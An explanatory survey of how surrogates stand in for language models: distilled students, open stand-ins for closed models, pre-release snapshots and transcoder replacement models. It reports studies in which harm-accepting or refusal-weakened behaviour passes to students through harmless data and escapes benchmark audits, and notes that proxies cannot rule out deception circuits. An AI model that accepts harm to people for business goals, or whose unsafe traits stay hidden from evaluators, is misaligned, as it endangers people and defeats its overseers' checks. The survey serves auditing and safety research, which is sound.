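A decision tree can imitate a risk score with a few dozen inputs, but not a model that writes text. The surrogate for a language model is usually another neural network. It may be a student trained on the original model's outputs, or an open model that somebody else trained separately. In safety testing, it may also be an earlier version of the deployed model.

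### How distillation works

A classifier computes a score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. In distillation, the teacher and the student both use the formula

p_j = exp(z_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k/τ)

where τ is a number called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. For example, suppose a teacher gives a photograph scores of 5 for "cat", 3 for "lynx" and 0 for "truck".

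| Temperature | Cat | Lynx | Truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 1% |
| 4 | 53% | 32% | 15% |

An ordinary training label for a photograph of a cat is just the word "cat". The teacher's probabilities also show that the photograph looks more like a lynx than a truck, and a higher temperature gives that information more weight in training.

The student learns by minimising

−Σ_j p_j log q_j

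averaged over the training inputs, where p_j is the teacher's probability for class j and q_j is the student's. For each input, this sum is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so a student that reached the minimum on every possible input would be a perfect copy. For language models, developers apply the same formula to each next token or simply train the student on text that the teacher wrote.

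The distillation temperature can greatly affect a student's accuracy. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports that raising it from 1 to 2 improved a 1.5-billion-parameter student's score on mathematics problems from 65.1% to 66.9%. At a temperature of 5, a smaller student's score fell sharply to 8.3%.

### Accurate students that don't copy their teachers

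Two models agree wherever both are right, so a student can agree with its teacher often without learning anything specific to it. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* controls for this by training a second student on a different teacher and comparing it with the first teacher. The second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did. An auditor who reports 85% agreement between a student and its teacher should also report how often an unrelated model of similar accuracy agrees with that teacher.

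A student can copy its teacher closely on easy tasks. In one experiment in the same paper, the teacher was a small network that had learned to read handwritten digits from only 200 images and was about 85% accurate. With enough images to learn from, a student of the same design agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images, so it must have copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

Copying was much less successful on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The teacher averaged the probabilities of five networks, and the student was a single network. The student agreed with the teacher on 84.5% of test images after standard training at a temperature of 4, and the best of many ways of altering the training images raised this only to 86%.

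The problem also appeared when teacher and student had the same architecture, so it wasn't caused by the student being too small. A student with the teacher's exact weights would then agree with it perfectly, but training didn't achieve this. After 300 passes through the data, a student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the images it was trained on. After 5,000 passes, far more than usual, agreement was 83%.

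Starting the student's weights closer to the teacher's raised agreement between the two to nearly 100%, but only past a threshold. A starting blend of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random numbers was enough. With 25% teacher weights or less, training settled on a different and worse solution. Giving the student the weights that the teacher had before its own training made no difference to agreement. These results may explain why compressed copies, which begin with the original's trained weights, tend to stay closer to the original than students trained from scratch.

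Ramesh and colleagues distilled language-model students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and also found no reliable link between how much a student's accuracy improved and how often it gave its teacher's final answer. On one set of arithmetic problems, the correlation was clearly negative, at −0.63. They also compared the written reasoning of students and teachers, and again found that similarity did not predict success. Their main measure counts shared words and phrases, so it would miss the same argument in different words, but a second measure based on meaning gave almost the same ranking.

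A rise in a distilled student's accuracy is little evidence that the student reaches its answers in the same way as the large model or makes the same mistakes.

### Safety behaviour can pass through harmless answers

A student can have its teacher's habits even when their agreement is low. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of the language model Qwen3-32B, one to accept a risk of human harm when that helped it reach a business goal and the other to avoid the risk. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions. They kept only the questions that every version could answer correctly, and trained smaller students, built on different base models, on the correct answers. The training data contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

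They then tested the students on ManagerBench, which puts a model in charge of an operation and makes it choose between meeting its goal and keeping someone safe. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model avoided the harmful option.

| Model | Harm-accepting version | Harm-avoiding version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher, Qwen3-32B | 24.9% | 56.3% |
| Student, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 58.7% |
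| Student, Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 51.5% |

Most of the 31-point gap between the teachers reappeared in the students. Accuracy on new questions would not have revealed it, since the two Qwen students scored 58% and 56% and the two Granite students both scored 64%. Reading the training data would probably not have revealed it either. Tang and Yen found that the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens at about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those positions out of training cut the gap from 28 to 20 points for the Qwen students and from 23 to 10 for the Granite students. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not shrink either gap by more than a point.

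When the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, the gap was smaller, and the Granite students hardly differed. The effect also didn't extend to all kinds of safety behaviour, because the students' willingness to answer harmful requests followed no consistent pattern. An auditor who knows that a teacher is careless about human safety has good reason to suspect its students, but still has to test each one.

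A student model can be unsafe even if its teacher is safe. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used 15,000 harmless instructions to distill larger models into three small ones from the same families. The small models already refused most harmful requests before distillation. The table shows the share of harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, that each student complied with. "Chat format" means that the training examples contained the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply.

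| Student | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | Ordinary training, chat format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

The last column gives results for models trained on the same harmless instructions without a teacher. This training also weakened refusals, and for Qwen it weakened them slightly more than distillation did. Part of the loss therefore comes from retraining itself.

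Budathoki and colleagues found the largest increases in compliance with harmful requests only when both the teacher and the student used the chat format. When only one of them used it, the Llama student complied with 11% to 13% of HarmBench requests, about as many as before distillation. These figures fit an explanation based on the combination of formats better than the paper's own, which attributes most of the damage to the format of the student's examples. Whichever explanation is right, using the chat format instead of plain text raised compliance by about 10 percentage points for Llama, 13 for Qwen and 5 for Gemma, and few audits would record which format was used.

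Other work finds that the amount of transfer varies between models. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) weakened the refusals of two teachers to varying degrees and distilled students from them on harmless data. The weakness passed to the Qwen2.5-7B students at every setting, but the Llama-2-7B students changed little up to a certain point and then changed suddenly. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained students on the reasoning of different teachers and found that a student's safety did not rise in proportion to its teacher's size or ability.

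Distillation can increase bias, so an audit of the teacher doesn't give an upper limit on the student's bias. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), students gave a larger share of biased responses than the teacher in which the bias had been planted. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) examined teachers trained to rely less on misleading shortcuts, such as a background that usually appears with a certain object. Some bias remained in the teachers, and students could amplify it. Students mostly agreed with their teachers on familiar kinds of data but often diverged on unfamiliar data, where robustness matters.

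### Eleven models and one sentence at a time

Many people who study a closed model have no distilled student of it and use an open model instead. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta measured how well this substitution works for eleven models: four Llama, four Qwen, two GPT and one Gemini.

Their main test was BoolQ, a collection of true-or-false questions about short passages. The closed models reveal only the probabilities of a few likely next tokens, so Chlenski and colleagues measured each answer by its log-odds:

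ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)

The log-odds are positive when the model favours "true" and grow with its confidence. To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and "false" 0.09, its log-odds are log 10, or 2.3. If deleting a sentence changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3, the log-odds fall to 0.7, so the sentence's attribution is 1.6.

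They did this for 3,270 questions and 27,516 sentences, then compared every pair of models, which gave the median r² values mentioned earlier, 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the attributions. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for attributions dropped to 0.168.

Random variation doesn't explain the low agreement on attributions, because repeated runs of the same closed models were consistent enough to allow an r² of at least 0.913 for every pair. The agreement isn't an accident either, since the models do respond to the content of the same sentences, though only moderately. When Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among passage sentences in the same position, on questions where the models had given the same pair of answers, the median r² fell from 0.404 to 0.017.

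#### Attention patterns

Researchers who look inside an open model often examine how much attention it gives each part of the prompt. One model's attention was almost useless for predicting another model's attributions (median r² of 0.002), even though average attention patterns were very similar across the open models (median r² of 0.904).

This failure is partly due to attention never being negative, while an attribution can be positive or negative depending on whether the sentence pushes the answer towards "true" or "false". When Chlenski and colleagues compared only the sizes of the two measures, the r² rose to 0.199. For sentences in the passage, after allowing for sentence length, it was 0.114. Attention therefore contains a little information about how much a sentence matters and almost none about which answer it supports.

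A better internal measure was how far a deletion moved an open model's final internal state, which accounted for 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions for passage sentences. This measure can help find sentences worth testing, but it also leaves out the direction of their effect.

### What changes when the correct answer is fixed

The figure for agreement on answers, 0.718, combines agreement on which answer is right with agreement on how confident to be. So although it is well above 0.451, the figure for agreement on reasons, the difference may not mean that models agree much more on answers than on reasons.

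Suppose two models have average log-odds of +3 on questions whose answer is "true" and −3 on the rest, with equal numbers of each. Around those averages, each model's log-odds vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the two models' variations are unrelated. The r² between the models' log-odds is then 0.81 over all questions, entirely because the two groups of questions have different averages. Among questions with the same answer, the r² is zero.

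Attributions don't get this boost. Each is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so whatever the model adds to every "true" question cancels out.

Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison among questions with the same correct answer.

| Questions | Median r², log-odds | Median r², attributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
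| Answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap almost disappears when the correct answer is fixed, and it reverses when both models are also required to be right. This requirement partly causes the reversal, because it removes all log-odds with the wrong sign, and a narrower range of values usually lowers r². The rows that only fix the correct answer are a fairer comparison.

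The models mostly share the correct answers. Beyond that, they agree about as much on which sentences matter as on how confident to be. Matching answers are therefore weak justification for using one model to explain another, since two good models will match on most answers whatever else they have in common. Accounting for the shared correct answers doesn't strengthen the explanation either, because agreement on attributions stays near 0.43.

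Agreement on log-odds is still useful for choosing among surrogates. Across the 55 pairs, those with higher agreement on log-odds nearly always had higher agreement on attributions, with a rank correlation of 0.94. An analyst can use log-odds to pick the best available open model, but still has to measure whether its attributions agree closely enough with those of the closed model.

That measurement also depends on the change being studied. In another experiment, Chlenski and colleagues rewrote the instructions that precede each question. The r² between GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's log-odds was 0.84, but the r² between the shifts caused by the new instructions was below 0.1. The same change in instructions can thus affect two models from the same company very differently.

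### Knowing when to trust the open model

An average r² hides large differences between questions. Chlenski and colleagues looked for a way to predict, from the open model alone, when its explanation would fit the closed one. They used Qwen 2.5 14B to explain GPT-4o and ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage.

The same sentence mattered most for Qwen and GPT-4o on 82% of questions in the top third and 47% of the rest. In the top third, a sentence picked at random would match GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time. Much of the agreement therefore requires no language model, but Qwen does better than word overlap alone. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the questions where the two models matched.

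The method works mainly when the passage states the answer outright, as it usually does when the answer is "true". A "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, and deleting a sentence can't reveal that.

The method also works worst where an auditor would most want it, on mistakes that only the closed model makes. When a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, the two shared a top sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the top third. When both gave the same wrong answer, they shared one 66% to 80% of the time. An open model can help explain a closed model's mistakes if it makes the same ones, so the auditor has to check the closed model's answer before using the explanation.

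### Cheap models that explain expensive ones

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. LIME may need 1,000 altered copies of each input, so explaining 50 inputs can take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100 with GPT-4o. To save money, they ran LIME and KernelSHAP on a cheaper model and used the results as explanations of the expensive one.

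One procedure uses a cheap model to explain an expensive one, with two checks. Before using the cheap model for a task, researchers test on up to 50 inputs whether its explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of the expensive model's own. Then, for each new input, they compare the two models' answers and, if the answers differ, pay for the expensive model's explanation instead. This reduced the cost of explaining GPT-4o by up to about 88%, and keeping only inputs on which the models agreed raised the fidelity of the cheap explanations considerably.

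Fidelity here means how often the fitted formula predicts the expensive model's answer on altered copies of the input. Formulas fitted to Qwen 2.5 7B had 89% fidelity to GPT-4o on a task of classifying sentences as positive or negative.

This measures something easier than the r² of 0.451 does, though it looks much better. Suppose GPT-4o keeps its original answer on 88% of the altered copies. A formula that ignores every word and always predicts the original answer then has a fidelity of 88%. The cheap model's formula has this advantage only if the cheap model gives the same original answer as GPT-4o. Keeping only inputs on which the models agree would therefore raise fidelity even if the cheap model depended on entirely different words. The correct answer raises agreement on log-odds in much the same way.

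The measure was very misleading for the smallest model that Liu and colleagues tested, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Formulas fitted to this model predicted its own answers 98.8% of the time but GPT-4o's only 26% of the time, when guessing would get about 50%. This is likely because the small model gave the same answer to almost everything, so the formulas could predict its answers easily without explaining anything.

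A better test is whether explanations from a cheaper stand-in model are useful for the expensive model. Liu and colleagues used them to shorten prompts for GPT-4o, removing the least important worked examples for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 60% of the examples using GPT-4o's own explanations, 55% using the stand-in's, and 46% by deleting at random. They report that the stand-in's explanations reached 91.7% of the performance of GPT-4o's own. But random deletion reaches 76% by the same calculation, and the stand-in's explanations achieved about two-thirds of the improvement over random deletion that GPT-4o's own did.

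Two-thirds of the benefit is good enough for shortening prompts, because a mistake wastes a little money and the final prompt can be tested on GPT-4o itself, but it is a weak basis for telling a person why a closed model rejected their application.

### Testing one version and releasing another

Thorough safety tests can take weeks, and training may continue in the meantime. A developer may therefore test a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and release a later version. The snapshot is then a surrogate for the deployed model, and it should be a better one than a student or an unrelated open model because the released version started from its weights. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also allows one model's assessment to support another's, and calls a model that qualifies "similarly safe or safer".

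Whether this is reasonable depends on how the developer establishes that the models are similar. Budathoki and colleagues found that a short round of training on harmless instructions more than tripled one model's compliance with harmful requests. This counts against arguing that the models are similar because the later training contained nothing dangerous.

Another argument would be that the two versions get the same benchmark scores. Tang and Yen's teachers provide a direct test of this, since both were modified versions of one model. The table compares the original with the harm-accepting version.

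| Test | Original | Harm-accepting version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Complied with harmful requests, HarmBench | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Complied with harmful requests, SORRY-Bench | 29.1% | 30.7% |
| Avoided harm, ManagerBench | 50.6% | 24.9% |

None of the first three differences is statistically significant. A developer who ran only those tests would have concluded that the new version was about as safe as the old one, although it had become half as likely to avoid harming people. This shows that equal scores on refusal tests are poor evidence of how a model behaves when it is put in charge of something. Tang and Yen produced the change on purpose, so their result doesn't indicate how often ordinary training has such an effect.

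Further safety training after the test does not guarantee that a student model will avoid harm either. When Tang and Yen gave their student models more safety training, one common method made them avoid harm less often. Another made them avoid it more often, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still did so less often than students of the original model.

A model can change while its name stays the same. Chlenski and colleagues ran their BoolQ tests twice, about two months apart. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical outputs in all five repeats of the second round, so it had no random variation, but the attributions had a correlation of only 0.925 with those from the first round. The company had evidently changed how it served the model. An evaluation of a hosted model should therefore give its date, and a developer's tests should include the version that users get.

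The most reliable check is to run the same safety test on both versions and count how often the verdicts differ. This takes little work for common failures, because if the verdicts match on 300 random prompts, the two failure rates differ by at most about one percentage point, with 95% confidence.

For rare failures, the shortcut saves almost no testing. Suppose the snapshot gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of prompts. If the snapshot and the released version get the same verdict on 300 prompts, the released version's rate could still be 1.1%. Reducing the possible difference to 0.1 percentage points takes about 3,000 matching verdicts, and by then the developer has run enough prompts on the released version to estimate its failure rate directly.

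A snapshot is most valuable when the full test is slow or expensive, such as a trial in which experts spend weeks trying to misuse the model. Repeating the whole trial on every version may be impractical, but the developer can repeat a sample of the trial's tasks on the released version. Those tasks are better evidence than a cheaper benchmark on a different subject, because they measure the behaviour the safety claim is about.

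## Readable replacements for the inside of a language model

A distilled student or an open stand-in replaces an entire language model. Chlenski and colleagues found that even models that give similar answers can depend on different sentences of the prompt. Researchers with full access to a model can instead build a replacement model, which keeps most of the original network.

A transformer represents each token of the prompt as a long list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, attention copies information between positions in the text. A block called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately. Its units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, so researchers usually replace the MLPs with more readable parts.

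### Transcoders

A transcoder is a second network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. It has many more units than the MLP, called features, but only a few of them are active on any one token. If h is the MLP's input and y its output, the transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_in·h + b_in)

ŷ = W_out·z + b_out

where z lists how active each feature is and ŷ is the prediction. Training minimises

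‖y − ŷ‖² + λ·Σᵢ zᵢ

The squared error keeps the prediction close to the MLP's real output. The second term, weighted by λ, is a sparsity penalty on feature activity. The objective has no term for readability. Researchers label the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each one.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders for language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, an older tool that reconstructs a list of numbers using a few active features. An autoencoder describes what the network represents at one point, but a transcoder describes a step of the computation, which lets researchers follow one feature's effect on another through the MLP.

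Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input at one layer but can add to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus

λ·Σᵢ tanh(c·‖wᵢ‖·aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the activity of feature i, wᵢ contains all its output weights, and c is a constant. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs about λ however active it is. The penalty therefore roughly counts the active features.

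Their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with 235 active. The normalised reconstruction error, which is zero for a perfect copy, was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku.

### Matching the original on one prompt

The simplest replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP output and leaves attention unchanged. The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made the test hard by keeping only tokens that the original predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%. Errors also build up from layer to layer, and the later features receive inputs unlike any in their training.

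A replacement that gives a different answer from the original half the time is of little use for explaining it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a new replacement for each prompt, which they call a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and record how strongly each position attends to every other, the numbers the network uses to rescale its lists, and the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. In the replacement, they fix the attention and rescaling at their recorded values and add the differences as error terms. On that prompt, the local replacement model's outputs exactly match the original's.

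With attention and rescaling fixed, the effect of one active feature on another equals the first feature's activity multiplied by a weight. Ameisen and colleagues draw these effects as an attribution graph that runs from the words of the prompt through the features to the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a well-known example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model produced "Austin".

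Error terms make any replacement match the original model on the prompt, so the exact match is not evidence that the graph is right. Suppose an MLP computes f(x) = x², its replacement computes g(x) = 5x, and the prompt gives x = 1. The original outputs 1 and the replacement outputs 5, so the error term is −4, and adding it to the replacement's output makes the two match.

| Input | Original, x² | Replacement with its error term, 5x − 4 |
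| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 1 (the prompt) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |

Even a replacement that always output zero would match the original model at the prompt, because the error term would contain the MLP's whole output. Ameisen and colleagues state that the match doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, and they compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and less accurate farther away. The comparison is a little generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation also has the right slope at its point, whereas an error term corrects only the value. In the example, the slope at the prompt is 2 for the original and 5 for the replacement.

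The size of the error terms is more informative than the match. Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the influence on the answer they could trace back through features to the words of the prompt. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", they could trace 61% with a cross-layer transcoder and 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer. The rest came from error terms, which have no explanation.

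### Intervening on the original

Researchers can use a graph to predict what should happen if they change a feature, then test the prediction on the original model. In the Dallas example, they suppressed the "Texas" feature in the original and put a "California" feature in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". This test shows how the original model behaves, but it still uses features from the transcoder. Šekrst and Geld conclude that such a test reduces the dependence on the surrogate without removing it.

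In a more detailed test, Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph has one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected from the graph, and the final digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but it gave 91. The graph correctly showed the separate paths but did not reliably predict the exact answer.

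Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features in the original model. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72. They then made the same changes inside the original model and the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Agreement fell steadily over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged much more than their directions.

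These tests are weaker than they sound, and Ameisen and colleagues give most of the reasons themselves. The strength of a direct connection in the graph depends on the transcoder's weights for the two features. An intervention uses those same weights, so it is almost certain to confirm the connection. Only the indirect effects, in which one feature changes a second and the second changes a third, are a real test. The researchers also often had to push a feature well below zero to change the answer, and they usually picked the range of layers with the largest effect. Finally, they held the original model's attention fixed during the interventions, so they tested a version with part of its computation frozen, which is itself a kind of surrogate for the deployed model.

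*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied circuit tracing to image generators. To guard against wishful interpretation of the results, ten of its experiments had people judge pairs of images without knowing which image came from the altered model.

### Familiar inputs and new ones

An intervention tests a mechanism on one prompt, but an auditor usually wants to predict what the model will do on others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) was an early controlled test of whether simplified models allow such predictions. Its simplifications were cruder than transcoders, but its tasks were simple enough to control exactly what was new in the test inputs.

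Two-layer transformers were trained on 200,000 sequences of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict a closing bracket at least ten positions after its opening partner. The transformers did this perfectly on patterns of opening and closing seen in training, and almost perfectly on new ones. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, they were right about 75% of the time.

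Attention compares two lists of numbers, called a query and a key, to determine which earlier positions matter. Friedman and colleagues reduced these lists to their few most important dimensions, as researchers often do to plot them. With only four dimensions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, it often differed from the original, which was still almost perfect. An analyst who trusted the simplified model would have concluded that the original generalised badly.

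Another simplification by Friedman and colleagues produced the opposite mistake. It made each position attend only to its highest-scoring position instead of spreading its attention. This version matched the original on both familiar and unfamiliar patterns, so those two tests would have suggested that it was safe to use. But on deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate than the original, so it would have hidden some of the original's failures.

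The dimensions kept by the reduction seem to carry coarse information, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth. That is enough for most familiar sequences, but the original model also uses finer differences between depths. Because these differences account for little of the variation in the training data, a method that keeps whatever varies most will drop them first.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention matched the original better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, although deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. One attention head (a unit that directs attention) copied earlier text. Reducing it from 64 dimensions to 16 left the prediction unchanged in 75% of the repeated-name cases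 in Java, and in as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language.

All these models were small, and each experiment simplified only one part at a time. Replacing every MLP at once could cause larger gaps.

### The same output from a different computation

A transcoder is less likely than a student model trained only on final answers to reach the original model's results by a different method, because it has to reproduce the original's internal state at every layer. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to two sorting programs that must have the same contents in memory after every step, and so are probably the same program. But a transcoder can still compute a single step differently from the original, and Olah constructs an example of this in the note, which is explicitly preliminary.

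The original is a one-layer network that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. It does this exactly, with two ReLU units per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Most of the training inputs are random lists in which many entries are zero. A transcoder trained on these alone finds the same units as the original. Olah then made 5% of the inputs the same list, p, which has a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 everywhere else.

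The original processes p like any other input and uses three active units, one for each 1. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects p as a whole and outputs all three 1s together. It also adjusted its ordinary features to stay off when the input is p. The output is the same, but the transcoder's sparsity penalty is lower because one feature is active instead of three. Olah found that such features depend on the product of how often the input repeats and how strong the penalty is.

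For example, the extra feature's activity could be ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), added to each of the first three outputs. The table compares the two near p, where the ordinary features are inactive.

| First three inputs | Original's outputs | Transcoder's outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

On p, the reconstruction is perfect and the error term is zero, so an attribution graph would look complete. But it would wrongly show the second output depending on the first input, and it would describe memorisation that occurred only in the transcoder, not in the original. An explanation can therefore be wrong even when the error terms are small.

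The slopes reveal the mistake. Changing the first input changes only the first output of the original, but all three outputs of the transcoder. Olah therefore added a term to the training that penalises the difference between the two tables of slopes, known as Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

In the concrete version, the two tables differ by 1 in six places, so the penalty is 6. Full tables for a real network would take far too much computation, but comparing the effects of random small changes gives the same result on average. Adding the penalty removed the memorising feature in Olah's example, though the ordinary features remained slightly distorted. Olah doesn't recommend matching slopes exactly in real networks, because each neuron takes part in many concepts and some of its slopes are unrelated to the concept being studied.

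Cross-layer transcoders have another way to reduce the penalty on active features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a toy model whose true computation was known and found that these transcoders can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. Suppose the original model derives "Texas" from "Dallas" in an early layer and "Austin" from "Texas" in a later one. With a separate transcoder for each layer, this takes two active features. A single cross-layer feature can respond to "Dallas" and add "Texas" to the early output and "Austin" to the later one, so the penalty applies roughly once. If someone then swapped "Texas" for "California" between the two steps, the original would change its answer and the replacement would not.

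The real graph for the Dallas prompt did contain the Texas step, so training doesn't always remove such chains. But it may have removed one in a case Ameisen and colleagues describe. When a prompt asked for Copenhagen's country, separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers, while the cross-layer transcoder did not. If the original model does work that way, the cross-layer transcoder's graph is shorter and easier to read but describes the computation incorrectly.

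### When reconstruction and replacement come apart

A transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLP's output numbers, but users of a replacement model want it to match the whole network's predictions. Suppose an MLP outputs the pair (10, 1) and the later layers use only the second number. A transcoder that outputs (10, 0) has a squared error of 1 but loses the only information the later layers use. One that outputs (7, 1) has a squared error of 9 but leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

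*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows in real models that the surrogate with the lower reconstruction error can be the worse replacement. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a much simpler surrogate, the original MLP with all but its most active neurons (about 50 per token) set to zero. On its own, this sparsified MLP was poor at both reconstruction and replacement. After they trained one linear correction to its output, it kept the network's next-token probabilities closer to the original's than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, although its reconstruction error was still substantially higher than theirs. Part of this advantage may come from the correction, which was trained directly to reduce KL divergence, while standard transcoders are trained only on reconstruction.

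They also found that many features in 13 publicly available transcoders were nearly copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output weights. In the late layers of Gemma models, these copies made up 58% of feature activity in the 1-billion-parameter version and 83% in the 27-billion-parameter one. The copies were rare in early layers.

The features that weren't copies of neurons depended heavily on the random starting point of training. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with 32,000 features from different starting points, about 94% of the neuron copies had a close match in another run, compared with about 9% of the other features. The slopes of these other features also matched the original MLP less well. Many of them are still easy to interpret. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase itself, which single neurons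 almost never did. So a feature can have a clear label and still be an artifact of one training run. A feature's absence from other runs doesn't prove that it is an artifact, since the original model may spread a concept over many neurons and different runs may divide it up differently.

High agreement on outputs also doesn't settle whether conclusions about a replacement model hold for the original. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that a replacement model for Qwen-3 0.6B had the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues found 50%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Ameisen and colleagues studied a different model and excluded tokens that were easy to predict. Such figures are meaningful only when measured without error terms, since including them would raise any figure to 100%.

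Mao and colleagues used the replacement to study a memory system in which the model extracts facts from conversations, manages a store of them, and later uses it to answer questions. For each task, they switched off the ten features that mattered most according to the graphs, then did the same with ten random features. For managing the store, switching off the chosen features changed the probability of the model's answer by 26 percentage points more than switching off random ones. For extracting facts and answering questions, the differences were 0.4 and 1.2 points, which could be chance. The model answered 34% of the questions correctly, so it was using the stored facts somehow, but the study did not find out how, even though the replacement had 98.7% agreement with the model.

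### When a search finds nothing

Some of the most valuable conclusions for safety would be negative, such as that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that finding no "deception circuits" in a proxy, their word for a surrogate, does not show that the target model has none, because the two may compute the same outputs differently. It shows only that the researchers did not find the mechanism in the proxy, which Barez and colleagues call far from a useful guarantee where safety is critical.

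Defenders of replacement models reasonably argue that positive findings can be tested on the original model. If a feature appears to represent Texas, researchers can predict what changing it will do, make the corresponding change in the original, and check the result. If the mechanism exists only in the replacement model, the predicted effect will usually not appear.

Barez and colleagues also suggest enforcing the match during training, using interchange intervention training. Suppose researchers think that a network adds three numbers by first adding the first two. They run it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then replace the part of the first run that should hold 1 + 2 with the part of the second run that should hold 4 + 5. If they are right, the network now computes 9 + 3 and outputs 12. Training can penalise the network whenever a swap gives the wrong result. For a replacement model, researchers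 would make matching swaps in the replacement and the original, and train the replacement until the swaps have the same effect in both.

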